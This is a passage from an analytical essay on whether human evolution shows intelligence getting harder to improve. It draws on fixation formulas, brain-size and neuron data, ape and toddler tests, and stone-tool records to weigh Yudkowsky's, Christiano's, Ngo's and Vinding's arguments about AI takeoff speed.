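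The formulas are sound, but they describe one mutation that starts with a single carrier. Many traits depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, several versions of which are already common, and selection can shift such a trait without any one version taking over. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depends on 1,000 genes, with selection so weak that chance played a large part in the fate of each gene. Selection made helpful versions only somewhat more common, but these small shifts added up and moved the trait far from where chance alone would have left it. Many tiny benefits can therefore matter together, but intelligence as a whole still has to help its owners reproduce, so this weakens Yudkowsky's point but doesn't refute it.

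The bigger gap in his reply is that *s* measures a mutation's effect on reproductive success, while the question is about intelligence. We can write $s = vg$, where *g* is how much intelligence the mutation adds and *v* is how much each unit of intelligence adds to reproductive success. If *v* rises, *g* can shrink without *s* falling.

We can work out how much room this leaves. Suppose *U* new mutations that improve intelligence appear in each generation. Each has a $2vg$ chance of spreading and adds *g* if it does, so intelligence rises by

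$$U \times 2vg \times g = 2Uvg^2$$

per generation. This supports Yudkowsky up to a point, because shrinking gains count twice. If *g* falls to a tenth while *v* stays the same, progress falls to a hundredth. But now suppose intelligence becomes ten times harder to improve because *g* falls to about 0.32 of its earlier value, while *v* rises tenfold. Progress continues at exactly the same speed. The typical *s* is about three times *larger* than before, so the mutations spread more easily even though each one does less for intelligence.

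This matters most for the comparison between *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. If the two gains in ability were equal and took equal time, a tenfold increase in *v* from the first interval to the second is enough to hide a tenfold increase in difficulty. With a baseline of 500 million years, *v* would have to rise several hundredfold. There is no direct evidence that *v* rose tenfold between those two intervals, but neither the fixation formulas nor the known limits on selection rule it out.

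*v* could rise if intelligence mattered mainly in competition with other members of the same species. In a contest for mates, the winner only needs to be cleverer than its rivals, so a slight edge can bring a large reward. As everyone becomes cleverer, the contest repeats at a higher level, a process biologists call runaway selection.

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* presents a computer model in which individuals learn social strategies, called memes, and those who use better ones mate more often. A bigger brain and a greater ability to learn let individuals pick up more strategies but lower their chances of survival. At first, this disadvantage keeps brains small. After about 5,000 to 25,000 generations under realistic settings, the benefits of learning begin to outweigh it, and brain size and learning ability both increase rapidly. At 25 years per generation, that is 125,000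 to 625,000 years, which fits easily into human evolution. The model shows that a late surge in selection could happen without any change in the outside world, though it can't establish whether one did.

Yudkowsky accepts that runaway sexual selection would weaken his argument. An AI working on protein folding gets no outsized reward for being slightly better than another, so gains that evolution rewarded for social reasons might be worth little to it. But he thinks only a "baroque" reading of the evidence can find diminishing returns in human evolution. One problem with that reading is that *v* has to rise about as fast as the difficulty of improving intelligence, and nothing guarantees that it will. He adds that stronger selection would undercut a more optimistic claim than his own. Brain growth seems to have sped up, but rising selection could explain that without intelligence having become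 easier to improve.

### A late start for the abilities that matter

Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the leap to human intelligence is weak evidence about what happens when someone works steadily at improving intelligence, because evolution didn't select for it steadily. The traits that natural selection favours change whenever the environment or the animal changes, and selection can't favour a skill because distant descendants will need it. Human intelligence is enormously useful to groups, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on what they know. An ability can therefore improve suddenly once selection begins to favour it. AI developers try to make every system useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to improve much more smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gives about a one-in-three chance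 to a "fast takeoff", meaning a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Christiano's argument is another reason to count only part of the 500 million years. If evolution selected for the relevant abilities during only a thousandth of that time, the gap is again 1.1 levels. A late start and a thousandfold rise in selection are therefore two descriptions of the same thing.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives about a 50 percent chance to Christiano's suggestion that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. He finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. Natural selection might have failed to do this because language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies. But many kinds of altruism face similar obstacles and evolved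 anyway, often by starting among relatives. If a little culture would have been so valuable to chimpanzees, it is odd that it didn't evolve the same way.

The answer depends partly on what counts as a simple change. A change could count as simple if 100,000 years of moderate selection could produce it. That is 4,000 generations, enough for about four mutations with a 3 percent advantage to spread one after another, or for many more to spread at the same time.

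A little culture may have brought little benefit. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy skills. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 links in a chain of learners, and at 95 percent it lasts for about 20. But improving from 50 to 55 percent lengthens the chain only from 2 links to about 2.2. Early improvements would therefore have brought chimpanzees almost nothing, while the same improvement would have been very valuable to a species that already copied well. In the notation above, *v* rises steeply as copying gets better. This extra value comes from skills that the group keeps, unlike the prize in a mating contest, so it might carry over to machines that learn from one another.

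Ngo also doubts the other half of Christiano's argument, that people will avoid evolution's oversights. He gives only a 30 percent chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. The field neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version of them in their book *Perceptrons*, and someone who had seen only chimpanzees would probably not have predicted how much culture could do. Developers also train systems on goals that are easy to measure, so an important ability may go without direct training for years, just as it went without direct selection in apes.

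*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a different objection. Evolution moves by small steps, so if it reached human abilities quickly, there must be places where small changes in a brain produce large gains in ability, whatever selection was favouring at the time. Someone searching for intelligence on purpose might be even more likely to find those places. A commenter on the post replies in Christiano's defence that evolution may have begun selecting for general intelligence only very late, and then made fast but continuous progress. If so, the earlier record tells us almost nothing about how hard intelligence is to improve. Fossils from after the split still tell us something, since progress continued while selection was favouring intelligence, but how much depends on how far that selection strengthened over the period.

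## Brain size: what a brain three to four times larger shows

Selection leaves only indirect traces, but fossil skulls preserve brain volume. These volumes rule out one strong claim about how much hardware intelligence requires. Yudkowsky remembers several people arguing that superhuman machines are impossible because steady gains in ability always require exponentially more hardware. He replies that the same rule should have applied to human ancestors, yet the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took a brain about three times larger, not a hundred times larger.

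How much this rules out depends on the size of a level. If each level of intelligence takes ten times as much brain tissue as the last, a brain 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's puts humans $\log_{10} 3.3$, or about 0.52 levels, ahead. The same tenfold rule gave only 0.005 levels when the input was years. So someone who thinks each level needs much more hardware than the last can fairly easily account for the human brain by saying people are half a level above apes. They can't say people are two levels above apes, because that would take a hundredfold increase in brain tissue.

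The comparison also mixes the effects of brain size and brain design. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between human and chimpanzee brains lies in their algorithms, meaning the way their neurons process information. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so he would expect humans to have evolved in much less time if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold had been enough. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* supports the idea that size was easy to change. It attributes the human brain's size mainly to a longer period of fast growth, from the womb into infancy, and traces that longer period to changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes.

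Better algorithms reduce the hardware that a given ability requires, as they did in computer chess. The threefold increase in brain size is therefore what human intelligence required after millions of years of improvements in the brain's design. With an ape's algorithms, human intelligence might have required a brain a hundred times larger, or been impossible at any size.

### Why a more efficient brain might grow

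Yudkowsky draws a further inference from the brain's growth by considering how else the body could have used the energy. If an extra calorie in the immune system, for example, led to more surviving offspring than an extra calorie in the brain, selection would favour animals that used more energy in the immune system and less in the brain. This should continue until an extra calorie adds about the same number of surviving offspring in every tissue.

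Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to a house that is already as bright as its owner wants, where more efficient bulbs only cut the electricity bill. But hominin brains grew as their algorithms improved, so he concludes that extra thinking was still valuable and that extra brain tissue still produced a good deal of it. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently may lead people to use more of it.

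A little algebra shows how much the argument can prove. Let *x* be the energy a brain uses and *e* its efficiency, so that it does *ex* units of thinking. Let *c* be the reproductive cost of taking a unit of energy from other uses. Suppose first that the benefit of thinking is logarithmic, so each doubling of thinking adds the same amount. Selection then favours the *x* that maximises

$$k\ln(ex) - cx, \quad \text{which is} \quad x = \frac{k}{c},$$

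where *k* measures how valuable thinking is. Efficiency has dropped out, so a more efficient brain stays the same size. If the benefit is instead $k\sqrt{ex}$, which diminishes less sharply, the best *x* is $k^2e/4c^2$, and doubling efficiency doubles the brain. If the benefit levels off more sharply than a logarithm, a more efficient brain shrinks.

Logarithmic returns are therefore the dividing line, and they are also the returns pessimists have in mind, since equal gains then take exponentially more thinking. But the argument has a gap, because under the formula $x = k/c$ the brain triples even with logarithmic returns if thinking becomes three times as valuable, or if the energy it uses becomes three times easier to get. Competition with other hominins could have raised *k*, and richer food could have lowered *c*. The growth of the brain shows that extra thinking was worth the energy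 it used, but it doesn't show how quickly the benefit diminished unless we know that *k* and *c* stayed roughly constant. Yudkowsky draws only qualitative conclusions from this growth.

The assumption that energy can move between organs has mixed support. One popular theory holds that larger brains go with smaller guts. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports that Navarrete and colleagues tested this on 191 samples from 100 mammals and found no such relationship, though they did find one between brain size and body fat. This weakens the case for a trade-off between brain and gut, but Yudkowsky's argument only requires that the energy had some other good use, and reproduction is a likely one. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) cites data on 536 species of placental mammals in which those with larger brains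 had lower maximum rates of population growth.

### Can a brain grow as a by-product?

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) describes a mathematical model in which brains grow to human size without any direct selection for brain size. This result seems to undercut the whole argument.

The model follows females whose genes control how they divide their energy at each age between the brain, the rest of the body, and mature ovarian follicles, which are almost ready to release an egg. The brain learns and stores skills, skills bring in food, and food supplies the energy for further growth. Fertility depends only on the number of mature follicles, and the chance of surviving from one age to the next is fixed, so selection acts directly only on the number of follicles. Under certain conditions, however, mutations that enlarge the brain also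 lead to more follicles later in life, so selection for follicles makes brains larger.

When González-Forero changed the conditions from ones suited to *Australopithecus* to ones suited to *Homo sapiens*, adult brains grew from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg. They grew because females had to get more of their food by solving problems alone, and because already skilled individuals still gained a good deal from further learning. Cooperation made brains smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills. Competition between individuals could start an arms race, but unlike the runaway contests in the model of Machiavellian intelligence, it didn't produce stable brains of human size.

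The brain being a by-product is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's argument than it sounds. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) distinguishes direct selection on a trait from *total* selection, which includes the trait's effects on reproduction through other traits. In the model, brains bring in food and food produces follicles, so total selection favours larger brains through most of life in the early stages. Yudkowsky's argument needs only total selection. The model also has to assume that learning has weakly diminishing returns, which is close to what Yudkowsky infers from the fossils.

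The model gives a stronger reason to doubt that an extra calorie ends up doing equal good everywhere. By the time brains in the model reach human size, total selection typically favours slightly smaller ones. They don't shrink because the model's genes control how the body divides energy during growth, not brain size itself, and no available change in that division would raise fertility. If real brains evolved this way, they could be somewhat larger than the value of their thinking justifies.

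The model's match to adult brain and body sizes is weak evidence that the model is right. González-Forero and colleagues estimated 12 of its 26 settings directly from data, but they chose the three that describe how females get food because those values gave the best match. Timing is a better test, and the model does less well on it. Brains in the model reach the size of *Homo heidelbergensis* within about 1.1 million years of a starting point like *Homo habilis*, an early small-brained member of the genus. Judging from fossils, this growth took roughly twice as long, although the conversion from the model's steps to years is rough. González-Forero says the work shows why human brain size *could* have evolved, not why it did.

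### Neurons and the primate design

Volume is a crude measure of hardware, because brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. A cow's brain and a chimpanzee's, for example, both weigh about 400 g. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a way to count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, counting the nuclei in samples, and scaling up. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that the human brain, usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons, has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size.

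The cortex, the folded outer layer involved in reasoning and planning, makes up 82 percent of the human brain's mass but contains only 19 percent of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. Humans still have many more cortical neurons than other primates. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives 16 billion for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees.

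Primate brains also grow much less than rodent brains for the same proportional increase in neurons. According to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a tenfold increase in neurons goes with a brain about 35 times larger in rodents but only 10 or 11 times larger in primates. Brain mass grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$ in rodents and as $N$ in primates, where $N$ is the number of neurons.

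This compact design is a hidden variable that human ancestors inherited, since it appeared long before the human and chimpanzee lines split. In rodents, the mass of the cortex grows roughly as $N^{1.7}$, where $N$ is its number of neurons. At that rate, an increase from 6.5 billion to 16 billion neurons would have required a cortex about 4.6 times larger instead of about 2.5 times larger. The savings were much greater earlier, when small primate brains grew to ape size.

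Chimpanzees inherited the same design, so the difficulty of evolving it counts toward reaching ape level rather than toward the step from ape to human. But that later step was easy partly because apes already had a brain that could be enlarged without changing its design. The same step might have been far harder for a lineage with a less suitable brain, and further enlargement would stay easy only as long as the design kept working at larger sizes.

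*Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compares rodents and primates and finds that each neuron uses about the same amount of energy whatever the size of the brain. A compact brain therefore takes up less space than a bulky one with the same number of neurons, but needs about as much food.

Human neuron counts are less certain than their popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the figure of 86 billion comes from only four male brains, a sample consistent with a true average anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Such wide ranges make it hard to say how closely the human brain fits the primate pattern. They cast much less doubt on the contrast between rodents and primates, which becomes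 enormous over large differences in brain size.

The total number of neurons is also a poor guide to intelligence on its own. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Only about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain.

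### Brain size and ability

Primate species with larger brains tend to behave in more complex ways. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues used published reports of five kinds of behaviour in wild primates: using tools, extracting hidden food, inventing new solutions, learning from others and deceiving them. They adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species, then averaged the results into a single score of general ability.

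Across 68 living nonhuman species, a brain one standard deviation larger was associated with an ability score 0.55 standard deviations higher, after the researchers adjusted for similarities between related species. Brain size relative to body size predicted ability less well, with a coefficient of 0.26 that narrowly missed statistical significance.

If equal gains in ability took exponentially larger brains, ability should follow the logarithm of brain volume better than volume itself. In one of their comparisons, volume did slightly better, with a coefficient of 0.55 against 0.44 for its logarithm. This is mild evidence that equal gains don't require exponentially more brain tissue. But it assumes that equal differences in score are equal differences in intelligence. Chimpanzees could also have a large effect on the result, because they combine a large brain with the highest score of any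 living species in the sample.

The researchers then used the relationship between brain volume and ability to estimate scores for humans and extinct species. Some of the results are below, with scores in standard deviations:

| Species | Brain volume | Score | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonobo | 341 ml | 0.14 | observed behaviour |
| Chimpanzee | 368 ml | 1.24 | observed behaviour |
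| Western gorilla | 490 ml | 0.02 | observed behaviour |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 426 ml | 1.19 | brain volume |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml | 1.27 | brain volume |
| *Homo erectus* | 991 ml | 3.57 | brain volume |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1,349 ml | 5.08 | brain volume |
| Neanderthal | 1,404 ml | 5.31 | brain volume |

The human score can't be used to test whether brain size explains human intelligence, because it was calculated from brain size. For the same reason, the title's "ten-million-year explosion" in ability, which began after the gorilla line split off, is largely an increase in brain volume. The score also extends a trend far beyond the data, since the largest brain in the table with a score from observed behaviour is the gorilla's, at 490 ml.

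Brain size and measured ability are only loosely related among the living apes. Gorillas have much larger brains than chimpanzees but score more than a standard deviation lower, and bonobos also score far below chimpanzees despite having brains of similar size. The way ability is measured may partly explain this. Herculano-Houzel notes that gorillas outperform capuchins, small monkeys with large brains for their bodies, in laboratory tests. But on the scores from wild behaviour, the tufted capuchin, with a brain of only 67 ml, scores 0.37, higher than gorillas. Gorillas may score lower in the wild because they can live on leaves and so have little use for tools.

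*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that even in primates, the best-studied group, it remains unclear how much the number of neurons contributes to ability. Results within species are mixed. Guppies bred for larger brains did better on cognitive tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no benefit from having more neurons.

Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and measured IQ in humans. Later studies with many more brain scans found a correlation nearer 0.2, so brain size accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in test scores. Some of this correlation may come from childhood nutrition or disease, which can affect both brain size and test scores.

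By a rough calculation, brain size would explain little of the difference between apes and humans. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if its correlation with brain size is 0.2, a brain one standard deviation larger goes with about 3 extra points. The growth from a chimpanzee-sized brain to a human one is about 12 standard deviations, which would add only 36 points, or 54 at a correlation of 0.3. A trend among living people may not hold over so large a difference, but the result fits Yudkowsky's view that size is the smaller part of the difference between humans and apes. He adds that John von Neumann, an exceptionally brilliant mathematician, evidently didn't need a brain twice the normal size. A brain 25 percent larger than average also can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have one.

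*Homo floresiensis*, a small hominin from the Indonesian island of Flores, is harder to explain by brain volume alone. Its brain was about the size of a chimpanzee's, and its estimated score is slightly below those of chimpanzees and *Australopithecus*. Yet archaeologists have found stone tools alongside its remains. If it made them, a brain of that size could support more than the formula predicts, presumably because it was organised differently from an ape's. Researchers disagree about its ancestry. If it descended from a larger-brained species such as *Homo erectus*, its brain must have shrunk, which is what the energy argument predicts where food is scarce and extra thinking brings little benefit.

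By contrast, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite brain volumes of 1,600 to 1,700 ml for several late Neanderthals, far above the average for people today, but there is no sign that Neanderthals were more intelligent than the *Homo sapiens* of their time. In their model, Neanderthal brains grow larger because individuals get 80 percent of their food by solving problems alone, compared with 60 percent for *Homo sapiens*, who cooperate more. A larger brain might therefore reflect a way of life in which individuals had little help.

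### Food and birth

Brains might also have stopped growing because the drawbacks of a larger brain became too great, even though still larger ones would have been much more capable. The extra food needed is easy to estimate. González-Forero's model uses a measured figure of 313 megajoules a year to maintain a kilogram of brain, about ten times as much as for a kilogram of most other tissue. Adding 0.9 kg to an ape-sized brain therefore takes about 185 extra kilocalories a day. Doubling a 1.3 kg human brain would take roughly another 270, not counting the energy needed to grow it.

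That much food is easy to get from a supermarket, but apes have to find and chew it. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argue that great apes can't feed both a large body and a large number of neurons, because raw food yields little energy and they have limited hours to eat. This would explain why apes have small brains for their bodies. Human ancestors probably escaped the limit, perhaps by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available. National Geographic raises two doubts. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which give little energy for the time spent eating, so diet alone might explain their brain size. And human ancestors could have got the extra energy from meat and fat without cooking.

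Either change in diet would weaken the inference from brain growth to high returns. In the formula $x = k/c$, easier access to energy lowers *c*, and the brain grows even if the value of thinking hasn't changed. But if food limited the size of ape brains, their size is little evidence of how useful a larger brain would have been to an ape that could feed it.

Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky thinks this is enough to explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, even if such a head would make its owner superintelligent. He doubts that human heads are at the limit, since many people with larger than average heads are born safely and Neanderthals had even larger brains. Brains can also get around the limit by growing after birth. Chimpanzee brains reach adult size between ages two and five, while brain scans suggest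 that human brains keep growing until about twelve. This slower growth requires a longer childhood, during which adults have to supply much of the child's food.

Limits of this kind can explain why brains stopped growing, but not so easily why they have shrunk since the Ice Age. Women had already been giving birth to larger-brained children, so the pelvis was not a new obstacle. Yudkowsky suggests that brains may have become more efficient when more thinking, or more brain tissue, brought much less benefit than before. Poorer diets could also have shrunk brains by making energy scarcer, in which case the shrinkage would not be evidence about the returns on a larger brain.

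## Language and culture: how much of the gap is individual intelligence

Human brains were shrinking after the Ice Age while people took up farming, invented writing and landed on the Moon, so bigger brains can't explain these achievements. *Cumulative culture* did grow over that period. This is the knowledge and skill that people pass on and add to over generations until it exceeds anything one person could invent. If it accounts for most of the human lead over apes, then comparing a Moon landing with a stick for catching termites greatly overstates the difference between one human brain and one ape brain.

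A simple calculation shows how much a small difference between individuals could matter. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction $\tau$ of what the previous one knew and adds *d* discoveries of its own. The total stock of knowledge then settles at

$$K = \frac{d}{1-\tau}.$$

A species that keeps half of its knowledge ends up with 2*d*, one that keeps 90 percent with 10*d*, and one that keeps 99 percent with 100*d*. Making every individual twice as inventive only doubles the species' stock of knowledge. So a species of good copiers could know fifty times as much as a species of poor ones, even if its members were no better at solving problems alone.

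The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* holds that humans differ from apes mainly in an early-developing set of skills for learning from other people, communicating with them and understanding their minds. Children use these skills to absorb what their group knows, and that knowledge makes them better at everything else. The rival view is that larger brains improve every kind of thinking, including memory, planning and reasoning about objects.

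### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two views against each other. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The children should have outperformed the apes on every kind of task if larger brains improve all thinking, but only on the social tasks if the cultural hypothesis is right.

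| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children of that age already have brains more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, yet they tied with the chimpanzees on physical tasks. In one of these tasks, which required using a stick to reach a reward, 74 percent of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23 percent of children.

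The children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tasks was uneven. About two thirds of it came from social learning, which was tested in only three trials. In each, the subject had to copy a demonstrated solution to a problem. Without these trials, the lead falls from 38 percentage points to about 20. Children and apes also did equally well at pointing to a cup to get a hidden reward.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the apes and children in this study and others like it differed in more than species. Only the apes were tested in cages, and they were 3 to 21 years old, while the children were two. The children had also spent their lives among people who point at things and look at what they are talking about, and several of the tasks required understanding these cues. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, apes did worse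 than children at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. But two of those apes had grown up in human surroundings, and when Leavens compared the children with just those two, both groups did about equally well.

Two apes are a very small sample. Herrmann and colleagues also have some evidence that unease with the tests didn't lower the apes' scores. The apes approached new people and objects more boldly than the children did, and boldness had no relation to their social scores. But being at ease with the tests doesn't make up for years of missing practice. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, review the wider dispute over captive apes and find that captivity can improve or worsen results. Losing a mother early may harm an ape's social development, while contact with people often improves learning. They advise against treating the scores of deprived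 or traumatised apes as the upper limit of what apes can do.

The tests may also be at fault. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes giving nearly the same battery to 37 parrots. They often scored no better than chance, though the same species had done well in earlier studies. On the social tasks they matched the chimpanzees, which might mean that chimpanzees are no better than parrots at understanding people, or that neither animal understood what the experimenters wanted. Psychologists routinely check whether human intelligence tests measure what they should and give consistent results when repeated, but according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, such checks are largely missing for tests of other primates.

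These objections weaken the claim that humans evolved special social skills more than the claim that culture explains much of the gap. If growing up among people raises an ape to a toddler's level, upbringing shapes even the abilities that researchers treat as inborn.

A larger problem is that the toddlers' brains were still growing, while the chimpanzees in the study were ten years old on average. Human adults are far ahead on physical problems as well, but they have both a mature brain and decades of teaching, and nobody can raise children without culture to find out which matters more. The tie at age two and a half therefore shows that a large brain doesn't bring an early advantage in every kind of thinking, but it doesn't show that an adult human brain without culture would be no better than an ape's.

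In *Darwin's Mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human reasoning differs in kind from that of other animals. Many animals can learn that two things look alike. Penn and colleagues think only humans can reason about relations between relations, using the role each thing plays rather than its appearance. For example, a person can see that a pair of squares resembles a pair of circles because each pair consists of two identical things. They think animals that pass such tests use simpler cues, such as how varied the display looks. They also doubt that language or culture created the ability, partly because people who lose most of their language after brain damage can still reason about causes.

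Two results in the toddler study fit this view. When they had to infer from a noise where a reward was hidden, children were right 85 percent of the time and chimpanzees 61 percent. Children also did better when the clue was a change in shape. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. If so, culture depends on a prior improvement in individual minds. That would make the gap between individual brains more important, but it wouldn't show that the gap was hard to cross, because a new kind of reasoning could come from one small change in the brain or from many.

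### How culture could enlarge brains

Culture may also have helped to produce the large human brain. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a computer model of this process. Each simulated individual's brain size limits how much useful knowledge it can hold. Individuals learn either for themselves or by copying others. Knowledge helps them survive and reproduce, but a larger brain makes them more likely to die, and this added risk rises with the square of brain size. An individual with no knowledge has a 6 percent chance of dying before it reproduces if its brain size is 25 on the model's scale, and a 25 percent chance if its brain size is 50.

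Large brains therefore evolve only if there is enough knowledge for them to store. When copying works well, knowledge builds up and makes a larger brain worth having, and larger brains allow still more knowledge to build up. Larger groups speed up this cycle because they contain more people to learn from. The simulations ran for 200,000 generations, about as long as the five or six million years since the split from chimpanzees.

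Under most settings the cycle never started, and individuals kept learning mainly on their own. Copying is useless when nobody knows much, so a population has to get past a stage when copiers do worse than independent learners. Populations that began as copiers could enter the cycle if copying preserved at least about 85 percent of knowledge, but those that began as independent learners, which is more realistic, needed almost perfect copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues deliberately put copying at a disadvantage, so the real threshold may be lower. The cycle also required inventive ancestors, an environment where knowledge was useful, and fairly equal chances of reproducing. When the best-informed individuals had most of the offspring, populations evolved large-brained independent learners and often died out.

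The model reproduces some patterns in living animals that nobody programmed into it. Among simulated species that relied on copying, brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. But other theories of brain growth predict similar correlations, and the model assumes that bigger brains hold more useful knowledge.

If the model is roughly right, culture could have strengthened selection on the brain, just as social competition could. Part of the extra 925 ml of brain may also have stored what others had already worked out, so the threefold increase in brain size needn't have brought a comparable increase in the ability to solve new problems.

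### Three million years of stone tools

We can roughly check this story by comparing archaeological evidence of when culture became complex with fossil evidence of when brains grew. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago, when hominin brains were still close to ape size. Toolmaking seems never to have stopped after that. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gaps in the dates of early African sites long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the skill. But this doesn't prove that hominins taught the skill continuously, because flaking a stone may have been simple enough for each generation to reinvent.

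Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, measured how complicated toolmaking became by counting the steps needed to make each kind of tool. ScienceAlert's *critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years* gives the results for 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites:

| Period | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Before 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
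| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | up to 7 |
| From about 600,000 years ago | up to 18 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture began around the time of the last increase, because a person working alone would be unlikely to invent an 18-step method. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) lists hearths and regular use of fire as other evidence for the same period.

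Brains had more than doubled from ape size long before then. Gingerich found two rises in brain volume. The later one coincides well with the jump in toolmaking, as we would expect if brains and culture reinforced each other. The earlier one, which ended about 1.5 million years ago, brought only a modest increase in the complexity of tools, followed by nearly a million years with little further change. Muthukrishna and colleagues allow for this early growth, suggesting that social competition or independent learning may have enlarged brains before culture became the main cause of their growth.

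Stone tools could easily mislead us about early intelligence and culture. Objects made of wood and hide rarely survive, and making a tool can take many steps without requiring a difficult idea. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) mentions a study of living African foragers, who are as capable as anyone else but leave few lasting traces of symbolic behaviour. Early culture may therefore have been richer than its remains suggest.

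Language is even harder to date. Colagè and d'Errico judged what kind of teaching each of 103 Stone Age cultural practices would have needed to survive. They conclude that people could explain things to one another, perhaps with gestures and some words, by 600,000 years ago, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These are judgements by modern researchers, who didn't grow up making such tools. Key discusses experiments in which talking helped people learn to make stone tools, and raises the possibility that *Homo erectus* already needed language to make handaxes some 1.75 million years ago, more than a million and a half years before Colagè and d'Errico's crucial period.

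A single decisive change therefore seems unlikely to have turned an ape into a human. Brains first expanded about two million years ago, toolmaking became much more complex 600,000 years ago, and modern language may have come several hundred thousand years after that. Farming is only about 10,000 years old. Even a sudden rise in complexity wouldn't prove a sudden change in the brain. Lewis and Laland's figures suggest that better copying has little effect at first and a large effect later, so copying could have improved steadily for a very long time before complexity rose quickly.

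### Gains that can happen only once

If culture explains most of the gap between apes and humans, that gap may be a poor guide to further steps. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans made two leaps from zero to one that can't be repeated. They went from having no symbolic language to having one that can express physics, and from having no cumulative technology to having a great deal of it. Physics already predicts the motions of the planets very accurately, so a greater mind could improve the predictions only slightly. Vinding concludes that the gap between AI and humans won't be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that people who expect it to be are crediting individual brains with what networks of brains achieved over thousands of years.

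Vinding's account of the timing agrees with the archaeology. He points out that early humans presumably had about the same potential to learn mathematics as people today but had nobody to teach them. Yet the timing also weakens the image of a leap from zero to one. Vinding says the change was gradual and has accelerated in recent centuries, and a process that is still speeding up doesn't look like a threshold that humanity has finished crossing. The process also didn't start from zero, since all the great apes have traditions they learn from one another, according to Kalan and Tennie.

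Vinding also uses chess to argue that the human range of ability is wide and that the best people are already near the top. A beginner has a rating of about 300, Magnus Carlsen reached 2,882, and a perfect player would have around 3,600 by the estimates he cites. But much of the distance from beginner to Carlsen comes from study and practice, so it is weak evidence of how much brains differ. Chess also has a ceiling at perfect play, while science and engineering may have no ceiling anywhere near human ability.

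Yudkowsky set out the argument from one-time gains in 2013, as a series of objections and replies. He begins by noting that humans have nuclear weapons and chimpanzees don't, but that there are also far more humans, and they can talk and write. Whatever part of the difference we credit to population and writing can't also be credited to better brains.

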